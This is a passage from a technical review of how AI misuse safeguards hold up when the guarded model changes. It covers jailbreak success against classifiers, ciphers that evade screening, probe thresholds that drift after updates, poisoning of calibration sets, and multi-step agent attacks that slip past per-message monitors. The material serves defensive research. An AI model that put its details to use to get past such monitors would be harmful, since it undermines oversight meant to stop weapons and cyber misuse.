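| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 18% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 17% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |

With maximum thinking, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on these questions than any other model without a jailbreak. The strongest automated attack reduced its accuracy by only 2% across the five sets.

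The loss remains on some tasks. It was larger on questions that require reasoning than on those that mainly require recall. Opus 4.6 lost 40% on average in a preliminary trial on longer biology tasks, where it had to search and delegate work. Harmless multiple-choice questions are also an imperfect substitute for real weapons work. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the loss when arguing that a model is safe to release, and the results support that advice.

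When attackers lose less by getting an incomplete answer, each answer that a classifier misses does more harm. Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model of a weapons project in which every step must succeed. A step succeeds 95% of the time if the attacker has a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. The attacker in the model is their best tester, who has a 60% chance of getting full detail and a 40% chance of getting half. Each step therefore has a 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77 chance of success. A ten-step project succeeds with probability 0.77¹⁰, or about 7%, compared with 60% for someone using an unguarded model. If a successor's half-detailed answers were good enough to succeed 80% of the time, the chance per step would rise to 0.89 and the chance for the project to 31%, even though the classifier would be blocking as much as before. The steps of real projects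 are not independent or equally difficult, so only the direction of the change is informative.

The classifier's task may get harder too. Sharma and colleagues found that their output classifiers unexpectedly did better on answers to unfamiliar jailbreaks than on answers to familiar ones. They suggest this is partly because the unfamiliar jailbreaks damaged the answers more, making them look suspicious, but they did not test this. If they are right, a stronger model that can write disguised answers fluently removes a clue the classifier relied on.

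The classifier may also fail to interpret the text it screens. Because it has to be cheap to run, developers build it from a smaller model than the one it guards. Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 could decode some ciphers that Haiku 4.5, the base of Anthropic's production classifier, could not. A successor could therefore handle conversations that its classifier cannot interpret.

An attacker who uses a cipher the classifier can't read would not necessarily get through, because a classifier can block an exchange for being in code without knowing what the code means. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to do this. It seems to work for most ciphers, but a few complex ones got past Anthropic's classifier between 52% and 92% of the time. Those ciphers reduced the protected models' accuracy by about a third, and for now this loss, known as the jailbreak tax, limits how useful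 they are to attackers. A stronger model would probably lose less accuracy.

### Upgrading the classifier

If the classifier falls too far behind the model it guards, the developer can rebuild it on a newer base model. Anthropic did this when it moved from the exchange classifier to the cascade, switching the base model from Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5. The main gain was lower compute use. The whole change reduced the safeguard's compute by a factor of 5.4. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a factor of three to the updated second-stage classifier, including improvements to the software that runs it. The cascade and everything else account for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

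Testers found vulnerabilities at almost the same rate before and after, 0.00885 and 0.00878 per thousand queries. The newer base model may have improved robustness while the lightweight first stage reduced it by failing to pass on attacks, or the newer model may have made no difference. With two vulnerabilities in one test and five in the other, there are too few to tell.

There is better evidence that classifiers generally improve with a stronger base model. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from five sizes of model in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, using the same data and settings. At a fixed false-positive rate, the larger classifiers caught more jailbreaks. The larger input classifiers also lost less performance on unfamiliar jailbreaks. This result matters most for reuse because a successor model tends to expose classifiers to unfamiliar text. More training data also helped.

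After an upgrade, the developer can keep the constitution and the method for generating data, but must retrain the classifier, set new thresholds and repeat the testing. Testing can take a lot of labour; testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system.

### Guard models on unfamiliar answers

Several companies and research groups publish guard models, external classifiers that anyone can use with any language model. Guard models often have to judge answers from language models newer than they are, so they offer some outside evidence on reusing safeguards across models.

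Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 external classifiers on answers from recent reasoning models. They put 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese to Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and to a version of each with its refusals removed. Dropping incomplete results left 5,000 sets, each containing a prompt, the model's reasoning and its final answer. Three larger AI models labelled every part as safe or unsafe by majority vote, and people labelled the cases in which the models could not quote evidence for their verdict.

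The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for some of the guard models. The last row shows roughly what a guard would score by flagging everything, calculated from the share of unsafe items in each column.

| Guard model | Prompts | Reasoning | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3 (8B) | 73.1 | 63.1 | 66.0 |
| LlamaGuard-4 (12B) | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
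| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| PolyGuard (0.5B) | 83.5 | 65.9 | 68.7 |
| PolyGuard (8B) | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| Flagging everything | 73 | 63 | 62 |

For 14 of the 18 guards, prompts were the easiest to judge and reasoning the hardest. WildGuard, a 2024 guard that predates both reasoning models, was among the better guards on prompts but lost 16.5 points on final answers. Qwen3Guard, a newer guard from Qwen3's developer, lost 4.8 points. This is consistent with guards struggling to judge answers from later models.

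The comparison does not prove this, however, because the guards differ in much more than age, and Wu and colleagues had no answers from older models to compare. LlamaGuard-4 also did worse than LlamaGuard-3 in all three columns, so newer guards are not always better. Size helped more on answers than on prompts. The larger PolyGuard beat the smaller one by 7.6 points on prompts and 15.5 on final answers.

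F1 scores also don't distinguish missed unsafe answers from false alarms. A guard that misses half the unsafe answers but raises almost no false alarms can score about the same as one that flags everything, and only the first would be usable in a product. A developer considering an inherited guard would need its true-positive and false-positive rates at the threshold in use. Both reasoning models are also small, so the test covers unfamiliar answers but not answers from a model much stronger than the guard.

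*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Every model's accuracy was lower on the new prompts, by at least 6.5 percentage points, and Nemotron-Safety-8B's fell from 64.8% to 24.1%. One possible reason is that the public prompts were in the training data. The study tested only prompts, so it is better evidence that old test sets can overstate a guard model's accuracy than that guard models do worse on new models' answers.

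*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes an entry in a competition that included classifying the safety of AI models' traces. A conventionally trained classifier scored 0.834 on validation data similar to its training data and 0.448 on the competition's test data. The team replaced it with two simpler checks, whether the request was harmful and whether the trace contained a refusal, and finished third with an F1 score of 0.66. Both checks depend less on how a particular model writes, so they are easier to reuse on a successor. But they miss harm that appears only in the body of the text, which is the kind of harm an attacker tries to produce by disguising a request.

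## Activation probes after the model underneath changes

Activation probes depend more on the particular model they protect than any other safeguard outside the weights does, because a new model produces different activations. Developers accept this because probes take very little compute to run, and Anthropic and Google both use them against misuse. The developer may only have to move the probe's threshold after a small update, but it has to retrain the probe after a large one.

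### What a probe computes and what it costs

A linear probe computes

z = W·ψ + b

score = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

As before, ψ is the list of activations, and the probe learns W and b in training. The sum z, known as the logit, can take any value. A logit of 3 gives a score of 0.95, and a logit of −3 gives 0.05. The probe can use the activations of one layer or join those of several layers into one list.

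A probe does one multiplication and one addition for each activation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all the layers needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, or about 377,000. A small external classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

### The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++

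Cunningham and colleagues first fitted a probe to all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. They reused the exchanges on which they had trained their external classifiers and labeled them with a classifier built from Sonnet 4. Using more than about a quarter of the exchanges did not improve the probe.

The labels caused a difficulty, because each one applies to a whole exchange while the probe has to score every token as the model writes it. A harmful answer often begins with a harmless introduction. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving that introduction a low score, although a low score is correct. The researchers therefore weighted the penalty at each token:

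loss = Σ w_t · L(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s/τ).

In this formula, y is the label, L is the usual penalty for a wrong estimate, and z̄_t is the average logit over the last 16 tokens. The sum in the denominator runs over all scored positions s, and τ, set to 1, controls how uneven the weights are. A position with an average logit of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with −3. Scoring the harmless introduction low therefore adds almost nothing to the total penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot. Averaging over 16 tokens keeps a single odd token from triggering a flag. The probe did best with both the weighting and the averaging.

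The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, with its threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the smaller of two external classifiers and almost as well as the one built from Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which matters for a biological safeguard.

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two external classifiers. The probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less on how to rank the attacks than the two external classifiers did, so one could more often catch an attack the other missed. The researchers chose each combination's weights on the same attacks they used to test it, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

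The production system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its probe uses that model's activations. Anthropic therefore has working probes for two successive models, but Cunningham and colleagues do not report running either probe on the other model. They reused the labelled exchanges and the training method, which took the most labour to produce, and fitted W again.

If an outdated probe stayed in that system and its scores drifted down, some attacks would never reach the external classifier, because the probe determines which exchanges are sent there. The probe also supplies 55% of the final score for the exchanges that are sent. If every probe logit fell by 2, the final logit would fall by 1.1, even if the external classifier still worked as intended. If the scores drifted up instead, more traffic would go to the external classifier and the system would use more compute.

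### Fine-tuning damages probes more than quantization

Some updates don't change the number or size of a model's layers, so an old probe still runs. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tests whether it stays accurate. Duan trained probes on the original versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan then measured each probe's AUROC before and after an update, without retraining the probe.

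Some of the updates quantized the model, storing its numbers with less precision so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. The others were forms of fine-tuning. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains small extra matrices that the model adds to its original weights. Merged LoRA makes that addition permanent, and QLoRA trains the extra matrices on a quantized model. Each of the 2,520 cells in the study is one combination of model, property, update, layer and random training sample.

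| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, five methods | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the type | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan's explanation is that quantization is meant to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning can rearrange the activations. The damage varied widely between properties. Across all updates, 57.1% of the cells for personal information had a large drop, compared with 35.9% for harmful requests and 7.9% for telling unsafe requests from similar safe ones. Fine-tuning a model's refusals did little harm to the probes that tell unsafe requests from safe ones, so retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the probe that monitors it.

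Most of these probes used only the user's prompt. In a small check of 12 cells, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes on the model's answers and by 0.030 for probes on its prompts. Anthropic's production probe also scores answers, so the main results may understate the risk for systems like it.

After an update, the model's activations usually still contain the information a probe needs. New probes that Duan trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) likewise reports that a fixed probe can become unreliable as fine-tuning changes the activations, but a newly fitted one still detects the property about as well as before.

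Realignment repairs an old probe without labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old model and the updated one, then fits a matrix A that turns each new activation ψ into an approximation of the old one. The old probe then runs on A·ψ. In a separate set of 216 cells, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired them all by Duan's standard of recovering at least half of the lost AUROC or bringing it back above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but the results were much better than it required. For harmful requests, AUROC returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, against 0.951 on the original models. The repair failed badly when Duan deliberately mismatched the pairs of activations, so the good results came from matching the two models.

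Duan also trained a program to predict which probes an update would damage, so that developers could test those first. It ranked updates of an unfamiliar type well. For a model missing from its training data, it was barely better than a table of past averages. However, the study included only two models, so the program had little chance to learn what carries over from one to another.

### How a threshold can fail while AUROC barely moves

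A probe can pass all of these tests and still be useless in production, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with a later public version and changed nothing else. They tested 16 updates, two of them also on a second dataset, for a total of 18 cases.

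In ten cases the false-positive rate at least doubled, which they count as failing closed. In one it fell by more than half, which they count as failing open, and in the other seven it stayed between those limits. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, was between the base version of Mistral-7B, which had only been pretrained, and the version trained to follow instructions. On a million harmless prompts, that is about 151,000 false flags instead of 10,000. AUROC changed by only 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 cases. By Duan's criteria, all 18 probes still worked properly.

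The table shows some of the updates. The second column is an average over 1,000 random splits of the test prompts, so its first entry differs slightly from 15.12 divided by 1.01.

| Update | False-positive rate after the update, as a multiple of the rate before | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
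| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both instruct | 2.3 | 77.3%, 83.9% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, both instruct | 1.2 | 73.2%, 74.1% | 0.978, 0.977 |
| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, both instruct | 1.0 | 74.3%, 69.7% | 0.979, 0.975 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to v0.2, both instruct | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

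The last row shows the case that failed open. The probe flagged about one eighteenth as many harmless prompts as before, but it missed nearly two thirds of the harmful ones. Users would not complain about this failure, and an AUROC test would not detect it.

Nine of the ten cases that failed closed began with a base model, which few companies offer to the public. A developer normally replaces one finished assistant with another, as in the last four rows. One of those four failed closed, one failed open and two kept working. Four updates are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the outcome also depends on how the probe works. Shire and Kim normally averaged the activations over the user's message. When they used only the last position of the prompt and chose the layer again, the Llama and Qwen updates between finished assistants both failed open.

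An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed within each group of prompts, with a mean of 0 for harmless prompts, a mean of 3 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A threshold of 2.33 then flags about 1% of harmless prompts. If a model update multiplies every score by 1.1 and adds 1, the harmless scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.1. The threshold is now (2.33 − 1)/1.1 = 1.21 standard deviations above their mean, so it flags about 11% of harmless prompts. If the update instead multiplies every original score by 0.9 and subtracts 0.5, the threshold is 3.14 standard deviations above the mean and flags fewer than 0.1% of harmless prompts.

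| | Harmless scores | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | mean 0, spread 1 | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| After one update | mean 1, spread 1.1 | 11% | 96% | 0.983 |
| After the other | mean −0.5, spread 0.9 | 0.08% | 44% | 0.983 |

Both updates keep every prompt in the same order, so the AUROC can't change. But the flagged prompts come from the thin upper end of the distribution, where a modest shift multiplies their number. The effect grows as the threshold moves further out. If the developer had aimed for 0.1% instead of 1%, the threshold would have been 3.09, and the first update would have raised the rate to 2.9%, or 29 times the target. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their thresholds at 0.1%, while Shire and Kim tested only 1% and 5%. Five cases failed closed at 5%, compared with ten at 1%.

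Real updates behave much like the invented ones. For 63 combinations of update and layer, Shire and Kim calculated the new false-positive rate from the change in the mean and spread of the scores on harmless inputs. The calculated rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 90.5% of combinations, compared with 73% when they used the change in the mean alone. Where the rate had moved a lot, those percentages fell to 77.3% and 40.9%.

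The kind of training in an update also affects how well an inherited probe works. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on two collections of safety data and on a collection of general instructions. On a logarithmic scale, the probe's false-positive rate missed its target by 5.4 to 7 times as much after the safety training as after the general training. They think safety training moves harmless prompts towards the probe's "harmful" side, but they don't claim to have proved it. They also trained only once on each collection. If they are right, the refusal training that every successor receives would tend to make an inherited probe fail closed, flagging harmless prompts as harmful.

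The extra false flags fall heavily on people who ask about dangerous subjects for good reasons. On 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe, a Mistral probe at one middle layer flagged 5.3% before the instruction training and 48% after. A biologist's questions about pathogens are much like these prompts.

Shire and Kim report a median AUROC loss of about 0.009 for their own LoRA updates, far smaller than Duan's 0.037, and don't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that they chose the best layer for each probe, while Duan's figure includes all six layers tested. They also trained on about five times as many prompts and averaged over the message, where Duan used a single position. A carefully built probe may therefore still rank inputs well after an update, but its threshold can still fail.

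### Resetting the threshold

The simplest repair is to keep a set of harmless prompts, run them through the updated model, and choose a new threshold that flags the intended share of them. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the new threshold lies near the tenth-highest score. This requires no labeling and leaves the probe itself unchanged. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim tried it, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target.

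The same prompts can show whether a reset is necessary. Across 156 combinations of model update and layer, counting how many stored prompts exceeded the old threshold identified 93.6% of the damaged probes and correctly cleared 88.6% of the undamaged ones. A test based on AUROC identified 1.9% of the damaged probes.

A reset corrects the false-positive rate, but the detection rate still depends on the new model. For the Mistral probe that failed closed, detection rose from 39.6% to 79.1% after the model update, then fell to 35.1% after the reset. The updated model was slightly harder to monitor than the old one, but the many false alarms had hidden this. The nine cases did not include the probe that failed open, but its AUROC barely changed, so a reset would probably recover most of its lost detection.

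A lower target requires more prompts. At 0.1%, the threshold from a set of 1,000 prompts depends on a single score, and the developer would need 10,000 prompts to have ten above the threshold, as in the study.

The stored prompts also have to resemble the harmless traffic the system will see. Shire and Kim cite concurrent work in which a reset missed its target when the prompts came from a different group of users. A successor model that attracts many more working biologists could cause the same problem.

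Recent traffic would be more representative, but it contains harmful requests. One method finds the old threshold's percentile among the scores of earlier traffic and sets the new threshold at the same percentile of current traffic. It worked well when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, harmful prompts filled the top percentiles and pushed the threshold up, and detection dropped to between 20.5% and 32%. A wave of attacks after a launch would therefore lower the probe's detection rate.

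Even a carefully stored set is unreliable if the wrong person can change it. When Shire and Kim mixed ten high-scoring harmful prompts into a set of 1,000, the new threshold rose above every harmless prompt and the probe caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful ones. A developer should protect such a set as carefully as the classifier itself. Whoever controls a model update could also deliberately weaken a probe.

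A developer who realigns a probe after a model update still has to measure its false-positive rate and probably move its threshold. Shire and Kim fitted two kinds of realignment matrix to three groups of nine updates and kept the old threshold. The probes still ranked inputs well throughout, but the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 updates with one kind of matrix and in 13 with the other.

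### Anchored probes

An ordinary probe is useless on an unrelated model, even if the layers match. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and the same layer size, so a probe trained on one can run on the other. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tried this with probes for unsafe answers, and the average AUROC was 0.497, no better than guessing.

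Their alternative is to describe each text by how closely it resembles a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors. They run every anchor through the model once and store its activations, joined across all the layers. For a new text, they calculate the angle between its activations and those of each anchor:

angle(u, v) = arccos( u·v / (|u| |v|) ).

With 600 anchors, every text becomes a list of 600 angles, whatever the size of the model. The hope is that texts with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other, even though the individual numbers don't correspond between models. For example, a question about nerve agents should be close to an anchor about toxic gases in both. The probe takes the angles as its input, so a developer can train it on one model and use it on another after running the anchors through the new one.

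Computing the angles by comparing a token with 600 anchors takes about 600 times as many operations as running a plain probe on the same layers, if operations are counted as they are for ordinary probes. For the 46-layer model, that would still be only about a thirty-fifth of the operations the 4-billion-parameter classifier needs.

In the safety tests, models answered prompts from two public collections, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, and another AI model, Llama Guard 3, labelled the answers as safe or unsafe. Bakker and Louizos transferred probes among six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they picked the transferred probe that had done best on the remaining models, so they needed no labels from the new model. They then tried three models from other families. The table compares the AUROC of anchored probes trained on the model itself with that of transferred ones.

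| Protected model | BeaverTails, own probe | BeaverTails, transferred | Toxic-chat, own probe | Toxic-chat, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.951 | 0.792 | 0.896 | 0.876 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.856 | 0.630 | 0.869 | 0.726 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.852 | 0.575 | 0.731 | 0.669 |

Transfer worked fairly well among the six models and badly on the two largest ones, although probes trained directly on those two did much better. The BeaverTails figures for the three new models are imprecise, because only 1% to 4.8% of their answers were unsafe. Transfer to GPT-OSS-20B also failed when the task was to predict whether the model would solve a mathematics problem. A transferred probe reached 0.524, while one trained on the model reached 0.787. GPT-OSS sends each token through only some of its parts, and Bakker and Louizos suspect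 this may be the cause but could not isolate it.

The losses were larger when measured at a fixed false-positive rate of 10%, a hundred times the target for a production system. With that share of safe answers flagged, probes trained on the same model caught 82% of unsafe BeaverTails answers, while transferred probes caught 63.5%. On Toxic-chat, the figures were 65.9% and 53%. When both the model and the collection of prompts changed, AUROC fell to 0.651 in one direction and 0.796 in the other.

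Anchored probes look more useful for small updates to the same model. Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen models to refuse more requests, following Duan's set-up. On the 7-billion-parameter model, AUROC fell by 0.048 to 0.081 for ordinary probes and by at most 0.012 for anchored ones. On the 3-billion-parameter model, it fell by 0.08 or more for ordinary probes and by at most about 0.04 for anchored ones.

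Anchoring probably saves a large AI company little work when a new model generation arrives. Its main advantage is that it needs no labelled data from the new model, but a company that already has labelled exchanges can run them through the new model and fit an ordinary probe. An anchored probe could serve as a stopgap until that probe is ready, or help a smaller company that has no labelled data of its own.

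### From small open models to frontier generations

All the published tests of reused probes ran on open models that are small by current standards. Shire and Kim used models with at most 9 billion parameters, Duan at most 7 billion, and Bakker and Louizos at most 20 billion in their safety tests. Bakker and Louizos also moved a probe from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion, where it nearly matched a probe trained on the large model (AUROC of 0.948 compared with 0.960). But that probe predicted the right answers to trivia questions, and transfer from the large model to the small one failed completely.

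The updates in these studies also changed the models less than a new frontier generation does. Shire and Kim had to leave out the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 because the layer sizes differ. The old probe can't run directly on a successor like that, so the developer has to fit a new one before there are any scores to recalibrate. A realignment matrix could in principle connect layers of different sizes, but neither Duan nor Shire and Kim tried one. The results are a better guide to updates that start from the old model's weights, but outsiders often can't tell whether a new version of a commercial model was made that way.

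Refitting is the option with evidence from a frontier developer. Anthropic's production system, with its Sonnet 4.5 probe, had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities of the four systems Anthropic tested. Fitting a linear probe is quick, and the labelled exchanges already exist. Those exchanges may be a weak point, though, because many came from attacks that earlier models could follow, and a stronger model may handle disguises that earlier ones garbled. A probe has an advantage here over a small external classifier because it uses the stronger model's own processing of the text. It is still unclear whether a probe fitted to old attacks would recognise the new ones, and a developer can only find out by attacking the successor with the new probe in place.

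## Longer contexts, tool use and agentic products

A safeguard can also fail when the product around a model changes, even if the model stays the same. Since 2025 developers have been turning chatbots into agents, models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Agents process far more text than chatbots do. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025) describes a coding agent that can work over millions of tokens in one task. When the agent runs out of space in its context window, it condenses its earlier work, a process called compaction. A monitor that reads only the condensed version may miss what the user originally asked for.

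Agents also take actions, so blocking an agent's answer comes too late if it has already run a harmful command. Harm can also come from a series of steps that each look innocent. A security team with permission routinely scans a network, looks up known flaws in its software and tests one of them, but a break-in can start the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes in its threat model a user who combines permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. A classifier that judges each message separately could miss such an attack even if it classifies every message correctly.

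### Finding a harmful request in a million tokens

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026) tests in detail how input length affects a probe. The researchers trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is hard because such requests closely resemble defensive security work and somewhat resemble ordinary programming.

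The researchers trained the probes on short prompts, with attacks of fewer than 10,000 tokens. They made the long test prompts by surrounding short requests with entire code repositories, and the harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Training on prompts that long was possible but cost 22 times as much, because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory.

A probe scores every token and then has to combine the scores. Suppose a 200-token harmful request scores 5 per token and ordinary code scores −1. Adding the request to 900,000 tokens of code raises the mean score only from −1 to −0.999. Taking the highest score instead avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If one ordinary token in a million crosses the threshold at random, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens triggers a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens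 does so 59% of the time.

The researchers tried several compromises:

- A moving-average probe keeps a running average that favours the latest tokens, and uses its highest value.
- An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight in the average.
- MultiMax has several learned scorers, takes the highest-scoring token for each and adds up the results.
- A rolling attention probe calculates a weighted average in every window of ten tokens and takes the highest. The researchers chose this one for further tests.

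They also tried about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The table compares the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged the same prompts by following written instructions.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
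|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% | 35.5% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% | 44.8% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% | 42.5% |
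| AlphaEvolve's final design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 6.6% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% | 20.7% |

The ordinary attention probe missed only 10% of short attacks, so a developer who tested it on chat prompts and then reused it in a product for large codebases would have had almost no warning that it would fail to catch attacks there. The rolling probe did nearly as well on long prompts as the probe trained on them, without the extra training.

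No design solved the other two problems. The rolling probe missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation starts innocently and escalates, even though it was trained on such conversations. The rates for harmless conversations are imprecise because there were probably only 61 of them, as every rate is a multiple of 1/61. The probe also missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had disguised, and the researchers concede that their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

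Pairing a probe with a prompted model worked better. In Google's cascade, the probe decides the prompts that look clearly harmful or clearly harmless and sends the uncertain ones to the larger model. The larger model handled fewer than a tenth of the prompts, and the cascade could beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, although the error bars overlap for most settings. But an outdated probe could do more damage here than in Anthropic's system, because Google's probe can block a prompt without a second check.

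Much of this work can carry over to a successor model, because a probe's design isn't tied to one model's activations. The choice of design also had over 13 times the effect that usually comes from training a probe 100 times and keeping the best run. However, the researchers tested probes only on complete inputs, not on whether they can flag an agent partway through its work.

### False alarms over hundreds of steps

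Agents also make false alarms more costly. Suppose a classifier checks each step of a session and wrongly flags a harmless step with probability p. If its errors are independent, a harmless session of n steps has at least one false flag with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The figures in this table are illustrative.

| False-positive rate per step | Chat of 5 messages | Agent session of 300 steps | Agent session of 1,000 steps |
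|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 95.1% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 25.9% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 3.0% | 9.5% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per step, about one chat in 200 gets a false flag, which most users would never notice. The same classifier would interrupt a quarter of the 300-step sessions. To interrupt only 1% of them, the developer would need a rate of about 0.003% per step. Setting that threshold so that ten stored harmless steps fall above it would require about 300,000 such steps.

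Errors within a real session are correlated because all the steps belong to one project. Fewer sessions would therefore have a false flag than the formula predicts, but the affected sessions would have many, and they would often belong to people who work on security. A false flag is also more disruptive than in a chat, since it can stop a job that has been running for hours.

Raising the threshold would reduce false flags but let more attacks through, so a second check of flagged steps is usually better. If it cleared 95% of the false flags in the 0.1% row, the rate would fall to 0.005% per step, and only 1.5% of the 300-step sessions would be interrupted. Long sessions also help the defender a little, because an attacker who takes ten recognisably harmful steps gives the classifier ten chances to detect the attack. That doesn't help when every step looks harmless, so the developer also needs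 a monitor that evaluates the whole session.

### OpenAI's cyber safeguards

OpenAI had biological safeguards before it needed equally strict cyber ones. It first extended the biological safeguards to a coding product when it enabled those of GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent for GPT-5-Codex. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), that model's cyber monitor parallels the biological controls built for ChatGPT agent.

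The monitor has two stages. A fast classifier checks whether content is about cybersecurity, with a threshold low enough to catch at least 90% of such content. A reasoning model then applies a written taxonomy to prompts, tool calls and outputs. The taxonomy distinguishes low-risk dual-use work, high-risk dual-use work such as large-scale scanning, and harmful actions such as stealing credentials.

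OpenAI took the two-stage structure from its biology safeguards, but it had to produce the taxonomy, topic classifier and expert-labelled test cases for cyber misuse. It also needed a new threat model, in which it assesses the risk of whole operations or campaigns instead of single actions.

On deliberately difficult cases, the reasoning model caught 77.8% of the prompts and 88.8% of the answers it should have flagged, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged should have been flagged. OpenAI accepted the false alarms to miss fewer cases. At first, it also limited the disruption they caused by sending high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber abilities, instead of stopping the work, as OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains.

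Before the launch, OpenAI hired people to attack the reasoning model while it protected GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex. The testers found six universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours and, in another 2,151 hours, 132 confirmed cases that the reasoning model should have blocked. OpenAI thought that the newer model would probably not change the results much. Cunningham and colleagues made the same untested assumption about Claude.

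For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI kept the threat model, the taxonomy and the two-stage monitor but changed what happens after a flag. It stopped switching users to a weaker model. For customers with an agreement that OpenAI retains none of their data, it began blocking individual high-risk messages, unless the user had joined its access programme for security professionals. Elsewhere it relied on monitoring and later action against accounts. The blocks were asynchronous. The check runs alongside the model, which saves time, but an agent may act before the check finishes.

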